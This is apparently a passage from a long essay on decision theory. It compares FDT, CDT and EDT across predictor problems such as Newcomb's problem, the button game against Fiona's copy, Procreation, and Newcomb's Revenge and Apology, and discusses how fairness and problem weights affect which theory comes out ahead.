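A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior does as well as the infra-Bayesian one in mostly risky worlds, and far better in mostly safe ones. The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage only over a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the danger. Having the Bayesian agent explore differently, by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, hardly helps when its prior is wrong.

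The prior has to be very wrong for this to happen. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If so, the higher-reward arm gains 0.4 a pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 a pull in a risky one. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm had the higher reward would therefore avoid that arm if it put the chance of a risky world above 4%. Aryal and colleagues tested priors of 1% and 99%, but none in between.

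Their program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems in which the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next. Its regret also grows in proportion to the length of the run. When there is no trap, the agent still gives up about 0.4 per pull to avoid one.

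## Predictors that reward or punish the procedure itself

Death waits for the agent in whichever city she goes to, however she chose it. A predictor could instead reward or punish people for how they decide, regardless of what they do. Suppose one pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows alphabetical decision theory, the rule of picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and fines everyone else $1,000. People who follow this rule do badly in almost every other case, but here they receive the $1,000,000. Anyone who follows a serious theory is fined, even if she picks the same act as they do.

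Yudkowsky and Soares use a predictor like this to raise an objection to their own view. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem favours followers of EDT and FDT in the same way, so one-boxers' winnings are no more impressive than the alphabetical reasoner's. They answer that "this problem rewards irrationality" is a good explanation of a theory's success only if we already know from other cases that the theory is bad. We know this about alphabetical decision theory, but a critic who assumes it about a new theory such as FDT is assuming what they have to prove. Critics of FDT can point to other cases, though, such as Bomb, where MacAskill thinks FDT fails.

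Their other answer is better. The alphabet predictor looks at how the agent decides, whereas Newcomb's predictor looks only at what she will decide. Perhaps an agent can't choose which procedure she runs, but it is much harder to argue that she can't choose how many boxes to take.

### No procedure wins every problem

Once predictors may respond to the procedure itself, no procedure can do best everywhere. The proof is short:

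1. Take any procedure and call it P. Take a different one and call it Q.
2. Imagine a predictor who can tell which procedure a person follows. He pays $1,000,000 to followers of Q and nothing to followers of P, whatever they do.
3. In this problem, followers of Q do better than followers of P.
4. P could have been any procedure at all, so every procedure loses to some other procedure in some problem.

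Followers of P can't improve their payoff by copying what followers of Q do, because the predictor ignores their acts. Adding a clause to P such as "switch to Q on meeting this predictor" doesn't help either, because he examines their procedure before they switch and can refuse to pay anyone whose procedure contains the clause. Even a rule that hard-codes the winning act, which can't lose when payoffs depend only on the act and the state of the world, loses if the predictor punishes people for following that rule.

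With a small change, the argument also covers predictors who can forecast acts but can't read procedures. Suppose that P leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and Q to two-boxing. A predictor can then set up an unrelated game and pay only the people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this predictor, along with one who pays people for following EDT. They accept that someone could design such a game against any theory, including their own, and think that losing one is very weak evidence about how good a theory is for making decisions.

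### Fair problems

They therefore limit their claim to what they informally call "fair problems", in which the agent has accurate beliefs about the problem and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in it. They say FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in all such problems. Their evidence is that they have tried and failed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. They don't know whether FDT is the best possible theory, or even what "best" would mean formally, and they would like a simple formal test of fairness so that people could check their claim more systematically.

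"How she behaves" has to include how a predictor expects her to behave, or Newcomb's problem would not be fair. On their account, Newcomb's predictor is fair because he doesn't care how or why someone one-boxes, as long as she does it predictably. If he left the box empty because a brain scan showed that she followed CDT, they would agree that he was treating her unfairly. Both predictors leave the box empty for an ordinary causal reasoner, but only the fair one would give the million to a causal reasoner who had arranged for a friend to stop her taking the second box.

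We can therefore call a problem fair if any two procedures that lead to the same acts in it also have the same expected payoff. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, and the alphabet predictor's game is not. The game that pays people who would two-box in a different game is also unfair, because two players can do the same thing in it and get different amounts.

### Acting differently from Fiona

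A footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper describes a game that is a counterexample to this simple definition. In the paper, Fiona is an agent who follows FDT exactly, and Carl is one who follows CDT. In the game, someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does.

Suppose there are two buttons, blue and red, and the copy gets the same information as the player. The player wins $100 for pressing a different button from the copy and loses $100 for pressing the same one. Neither has any way to randomize.

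Fiona compares the two possible outputs of her decision function, "blue" and "red". Her copy will press whichever button she does, and she will lose $100 either way, so the options tie. Suppose she breaks ties alphabetically, so that she and the copy both press blue. Carl, who follows CDT, can work this out. He treats the copy's choice as fixed, so he presses red and wins $100. An evidential reasoner also presses red, because her choice is no evidence of what a copy of somebody else will do. Fiona also knows that the copy will press blue, but she can't use the information, because the copy would draw the same conclusion from it as she did.

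Yudkowsky and Soares find the game intuitively unfair to Fiona. They think we should compare her result with what Carl gets when he has to act differently from a copy of Carl. He then loses every time, for the same reason that she does:

| | Against Fiona's copy | Against Carl's copy | Against the player's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona | −$100 | $100, if she can work out what Carl's copy will press | −$100 |
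| Carl | $100 | −$100 | −$100 |

If everyone plays against her own copy, everyone loses and no theory comes out ahead.

But the game against Fiona's copy is fair by the simple definition, which considers only the outcome of each act, and FDT loses it. Everyone who presses red wins and everyone who presses blue loses, however they decided. Nobody reads the player's thoughts or tries to predict her. For anyone but Fiona, the game is the same as a machine with a winning button and a losing button.

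A defender of FDT could require that we translate a problem for each player before comparing scores, replacing Fiona's copy with a copy of the player. This produces a harmless tie in the button game, but it determines who wins the prisoner's dilemma. When each player faces her own twin, followers of FDT get $1,000,000 and followers of CDT get $1,000. Suppose instead that every player faces Fiona's copy, which always believes that it faces its twin. The copy cooperates, so Fiona gets $1,000,000 and Carl, who defects, gets $1,001,000. Translating the problem therefore moves Fiona from $1,000 behind Carl to $999,000 ahead of him.

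We would therefore need a rule for which parts of a problem to translate, because without one, people can translate whichever parts make their own theory win. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is still unclear how to translate problems in a reasonably principled and general way, or whether every unfair problem has a counterpart for other theories.

### Winning over a class of problems

Daniel Hintze had already tried to compare theories over classes of problems in his 2014 Arizona State University thesis, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite. In the usual sense, one theory dominates another over a class if it does at least as well in every problem and better in at least one. One advantage over averaging is that nobody has to decide how much each problem counts.

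FDT dominates CDT in average winnings over a class containing Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the twins' dilemma. It still does if we add Ruth's decision about the flat, where the two theories agree. But if we add the button game with Fiona's copy, neither theory dominates, because Carl wins that game. A single problem like this is enough to end dominance, so the strength of the result depends on the reasons for leaving such problems out.

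### Whose idea of fairness?

Critics of FDT think that its defenders chose those reasons to suit the theory. Schwarz asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. If it means that her behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems, and evidential theorists will call this the right standard. If it means that the outcome would be different if she behaved differently, causal theorists will accept this definition of fairness but deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because her payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which she can't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT's followers do better in the long run in many, but not all, fair problems, but he calls this reading "tailored to FDT".

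In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that claiming victory over a class of problems without being able to define the class or explain why it is interesting is a weak argument. He adds that calling FDT superior in the classic cases begs the question, because causal theorists think two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and the dispute is about how to understand expected utility. One reader of *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposed a rival definition of fairness under which Newcomb's problem is clearly unfair, because the predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful act in their situation. That reader counted ordinary prisoner's dilemmas as fair.

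The charge is partly right. The simple definition of fairness doesn't look tailored to FDT, since it doesn't mention any theory and a causal theorist could use it to explain what is wrong with the alphabet predictor. But it counts the button game as fair, and FDT loses to Carl in that game. To exclude the game, a defender of FDT has to let the copy's choice vary with the player's, which is how followers of FDT already reason. So the claim that FDT never loses depends on a definition of fairness that isn't neutral.

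### Testing the Procreation case

Schwarz's case of the man deciding whether to have children, which he calls Procreation, is a harder test than the button game because nobody in it sets out to punish anyone. Suppose that a happy childless life is worth 100 to the man, a miserable life with children 10, and never having existed 0. Let r be the probability that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and assume that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. Under FDT, the two outputs are worth:

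Have children: 10

Stay childless: 100(1 − r)

So he has children if r is above 0.9. Schwarz requires only a "significant probability" that the man would not have existed, but with these values that is not enough by itself. If r were 0.3, FDT would lead him to have children only if a miserable life were worth more than 70. Schwarz can choose the values, though, so suppose that r is 0.95. Under FDT, the man then compares 10 with 5 and has children. Under CDT, he reasons that he exists whatever he does now, so he compares 10 with 100 and stays childless.

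By the simple definition this problem is fair, because any man who faces it gets 100 by staying childless and 10 by having children, whichever theory he follows. Followers of CDT finish 90 ahead. A defender of FDT can reply that we should change the father's theory along with the son's. Suppose for simplicity that the father certainly faced the same choice with the same values:

| | Father | Son |
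|---|---|---|
| Both follow FDT | 10 | 10 |
| Both follow CDT | 100 | 0, because he never exists |
| Father follows FDT, son follows CDT | 10 | 100 |

The son does better if both follow FDT than if both follow CDT, which may be the kind of statistical advantage that Schwarz said he couldn't see. But this comparison requires scoring a son who never exists as zero and ignoring the 90 that the father loses. It is also useless as advice to the son, since he can't change which theory his father followed. He does best if he follows CDT and his father didn't, just as Carl benefits from playing against Fiona's copy.

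Yudkowsky and Soares could instead call the problem unfair because the outcome depends on what the father chose. But the outcome of the twins' dilemma also depends on what the other twin chooses. If Procreation is unfair for this reason, then so is the twins' dilemma, which is one of the best cases for FDT. Schwarz's example is therefore a counterexample to the claim that FDT never loses in a fair problem, at least until someone explains why depending on the father's choice is unfair and depending on the twin's is not.

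### Making everyone follow one theory

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without saying how they are measuring performance. He takes the point of view of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow some theory, perhaps through education or regulation, and wants to know which theory would make people best off on average. The score of a theory d is

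E(U(d))

where U(d) is the utility that a randomly chosen person would get if everyone's decision theory were set to d.

He proves his main results under two assumptions. People have correct beliefs about whatever their theory requires them to calculate, and their theory affects their utility only through the act it leads to. In symbols, the second assumption is

U(a, d) = U(a)

so that someone who does a gets the same utility whichever theory d she follows. Under these assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as any theory that has everyone do the same thing, and this includes EDT. The reason is simple. If a theory matters only through the act, its score is the average effect of having everyone do that act, and causal reasoners choose the act for which this is highest.

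Suppose that 30% of people in the smoking lesion problem have the lesion. Then 30.4% get cancer whichever theory everyone follows, because no theory removes anybody's lesion. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke and average 697,000, compared with 696,000 if everyone follows EDT and abstains. Bentham's Bulldog had argued that followers of EDT tend to end up better off in this case because they are less likely to smoke and so are healthier on average. This would be true only if following EDT were itself a sign of not having the lesion, and teaching people EDT would not make them any healthier.

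Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which each agent maximises her own utility rather than an average over people like her. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be worse off, and count a good result as 1 and a bad one as 0. If everyone follows CDT, they all smoke and average 0.6, whereas if everyone follows personal decision theory, each does what is better for her and they average 1. Sjölander proves that no theory can beat personal decision theory under his two assumptions. But having correct beliefs, for this theory, means knowing for certain how each act would turn out for oneself. Anyone who knows that can't lose by acting on it, so the result doesn't tell us much about how to choose under uncertainty.

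### When the theory bypasses the act

Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption. Sjölander points out that the predictor may be able to use people's eye movements, body language or neural activity, and that these could be affected by the theory they follow. If so, a person's theory helps determine whether the million is in the box, and it does so by a route that doesn't pass through her act. His theorem no longer applies, so he works out the scores directly. If the transparent box holds x and the opaque box may hold z, a theory scores

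x × (share of people who take both boxes) + z × (1 − share forecast to take both boxes)

Everyone takes both boxes under CDT. Everyone takes one under EDT, provided the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be how much the chance of a two-boxing forecast rises if the policy-maker switches everyone from EDT to CDT. The switch gains x per person and costs zΔ, so CDT scores higher if

Δ < x / z

At the usual stakes, x / z is 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.001. These examples show how the scores change with Δ:

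| What the predictor uses | Two-boxing forecasts if all follow EDT | Two-boxing forecasts if all follow CDT | Average under EDT | Average under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only age, sex and education | 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Faint traces of the theory as well | 50% | 50.1% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| A good model of how people decide | 1% | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A predictor can be very accurate even when Δ is zero. Suppose he bases his forecasts on people's education, and is right about 99% of them because their education shaped how they decide. If the policy-maker changed how everyone decides but left their education as it was, his forecasts would stay the same and many of them would become wrong. Δ is therefore zero, and CDT scores higher. Neal reached a similar verdict about predictors who sort people into categories.

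Sjölander notes in an appendix that a theory telling people to choose at random could beat both EDT and CDT. Suppose the predictor always forecasts whichever act is more likely. Someone who takes both boxes 49% of the time then always finds the million and averages $1,000,490.

He doesn't score FDT, but he assumes that any two theories that lead everyone to the same act are equally likely to produce a given forecast. FDT therefore scores the same as EDT if it leads to one-boxing and the same as CDT if it leads to two-boxing. If the predictor relies on body language, an agent who follows FDT strictly may have to take both boxes. She would then earn less than a follower of EDT if body language varies enough with people's theories, even though the problem is fair by the simple definition.

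Sjölander's assumption about forecasts is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky and Soares call Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor treats all one-boxing procedures alike, and Sjölander agrees that the predictor does this. But Newcomb's problem still violates Sjölander's requirement that a theory affect the payoff only through the act. A follower of EDT who is predictably a one-boxer, but who takes both boxes because her hand slips, probably gets $1,001,000. A follower of CDT who takes both boxes probably gets $1,000. They did the same thing and got different amounts because they followed different theories. Yudkowsky and Soares see nothing unfair in this, since the two procedures normally lead to different acts.

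Given accurate beliefs, CDT provably beats EDT over the narrow class of problems in which only the act performed can matter. Newcomb's problem belongs only to a wider class, in which forecasts of the act can matter too. The fact that a theory wins in one class doesn't show that the class is the right test. Sjölander accepts that the right measure depends on the perspective we adopt, and his is a good one for deciding what to teach people. From it, someone already standing in front of the boxes can learn only which procedure she might wish she had been taught. His model also assumes that people act independently of one another, so it doesn't yet cover twins.

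### Newcomb's Revenge

The argument about fairness resumed in June 2026, when Bentham's Bulldog described a predictor who offers people a box containing $1,000,000 if they would two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing if they would one-box. In this case, "it's the two-boxers who are rich." The blogger concedes that this may look unfair but thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because it also ties people's money to their judgments in a decision problem.

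*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, written in reply, calls this game Newcomb's Revenge and adds a spare $1,000 that the player may take or leave without affecting anything else. Its defence of FDT starts from what the predictor has to do in order to make FDT lose. He simulates the agent facing Newcomb's problem and sees what she does. If the simulated agent knows that Newcomb's Revenge is the game really going on, she also knows that her answer will determine whether the real agent gets the million. Under FDT, she compares four policies:

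| Answer in the simulated Newcomb's problem | Choice in the real game | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Leave the $1,000 | $0 |
| One box | Take the $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two boxes | Leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The last policy is best, so she two-boxes in the simulation, takes the spare $1,000 and does exactly as well as a causal reasoner. FDT does worse only if the predictor deceives the simulated agent into thinking she faces the ordinary problem.

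According to the essay, predictors can make any theory win if they are allowed to deceive people. In a simple example from a follow-up comment, someone tells the agent that A pays $10 and B pays nothing, when the truth is the reverse. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing. Followers of "Bad Decision Theory", who do the opposite of whatever CDT recommends, choose B and get $10.

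One reader of the essay found it unnatural to demand that the simulated agent know about the real game. To find out what someone would do in the ordinary problem, a predictor has to present her with that problem, and telling her that she is a simulation would spoil the test. The author replied that she needs to know only that she might be one, and offered a case to show what follows. In Mini Newcomb, the boxes hold $1 and possibly $1,000. In Bloody Revenge, the player gets $1,000,000,000 if she would two-box in Mini Newcomb. If both games are going on and the agent cares equally about both, FDT tells her to two-box in Mini Newcomb, because the $999 she would gain by one-boxing is trivial compared with a billion. So we can't say what FDT recommends in Mini Newcomb without knowing which other games are being played and how likely each of them is.

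Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate reason to call Newcomb's Revenge unfair, which doesn't depend on deception. The payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem, so nothing she could do, or be expected to do, in Newcomb's Revenge affects whether she gets the million. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to what she will do in that same problem. So the two games are not unfair in the same way, contrary to what Bentham's Bulldog claims. A causal theorist can still answer that nothing the agent does in front of Newcomb's boxes affects whether she gets the million either.

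### Weighting the problems

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* gives Newcomb's Revenge a mirror image called Newcomb's Apology, in which the predictor pays the million to people who would one-box in the ordinary problem. If the predictors are perfect and deceive the simulated agents, the scores are:

| | FDT | CDT | FDT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
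| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

To get an overall score, we have to decide how much each problem counts. Let n, r and a be the weights of the ordinary problem, Revenge and Apology, adding up to 1. FDT's overall lead is

999,000n − 1,000,000r + 1,000,000a

and CDT comes out ahead if r is greater than a + 0.999n. Different weights give very different rankings:

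| Newcomb's problem | Revenge | Apology | FDT's average | CDT's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $667,333 | $334,333 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | $500,750 | $501,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | $400,800 | $601,000 |

The essay argues that Revenge and Apology are symmetrical and so deserve equal weight. They then cancel out, and FDT comes out ahead because it does better in the ordinary problem. By the same reasoning, a predictor who pays people for following CDT cancels out one who pays them for following FDT.

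Ignorance could justify equal weights, since we have no more reason to expect a predictor who favours two-boxers than one who favours one-boxers, but it doesn't tell us what to weight equally. The predictors in the ordinary problem and in Apology both pay people who would one-box, while the predictor in Revenge pays people who would two-box. If we give half the weight to Revenge and split the other half evenly between the ordinary problem and Apology, we get the third row of the table, where CDT is $250 ahead.

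A defender of FDT has a good reply to this. The true mirror image of Newcomb's problem is a game in which the predictor announces that he has put the million in the box for people he expects to take both boxes in that same game. An agent who knows this takes both boxes under either FDT or CDT, and gets $1,001,000. One of the essay's readers similarly argued that if we design a situation in which one-boxing is obviously a bad decision, followers of FDT start two-boxing. So if we pair every honest game with its mirror image, FDT does better than CDT in the honest game and equally well in the mirror image, because a follower of CDT takes both boxes in each. This is a stronger argument than the symmetry between Revenge and Apology, because it doesn't depend on ignoring anything. However, it assumes that average winnings are the right measure, which two-boxers have long denied in reply to the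 one-boxers' question "why ain'cha rich?"

We could instead weight problems by how often people face them, but we have no reason to expect equal weights. The essay points out that people often make offers that depend on a forecast, such as offering a job to someone who seems unlikely to slack off. Bentham's Bulldog gives a real-world example on the other side: philosophers tend to think that anyone who adopts FDT is silly, which would make the adopter sad. Such job offers seem much more common and more important than philosophers' disdain, so frequencies probably favour people with reliable dispositions. But nobody has measured these frequencies, and some of those people may be reliable because of what they care about, not because of the theory they follow.

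The weights could also be the agent's own probabilities for the three games. Suppose she knows the weights but can't tell whether she is facing the ordinary problem or is a simulation in one of the other two games. Under FDT, she then uses the same formula and takes both boxes whenever r is greater than a + 0.999n. With the weights in the last row of the table, she averages $601,000, the same as a causal reasoner. As long as her probabilities match the weights, she never does worse than a causal reasoner, whatever the weights are. One reader saw no reason for an AI system, which might really face predictors like these, to assume that its probabilities would match the weights. If the agent thinks the three games are equally likely when the last row is correct, she takes one box and averages $200,200 less than a causal reasoner.
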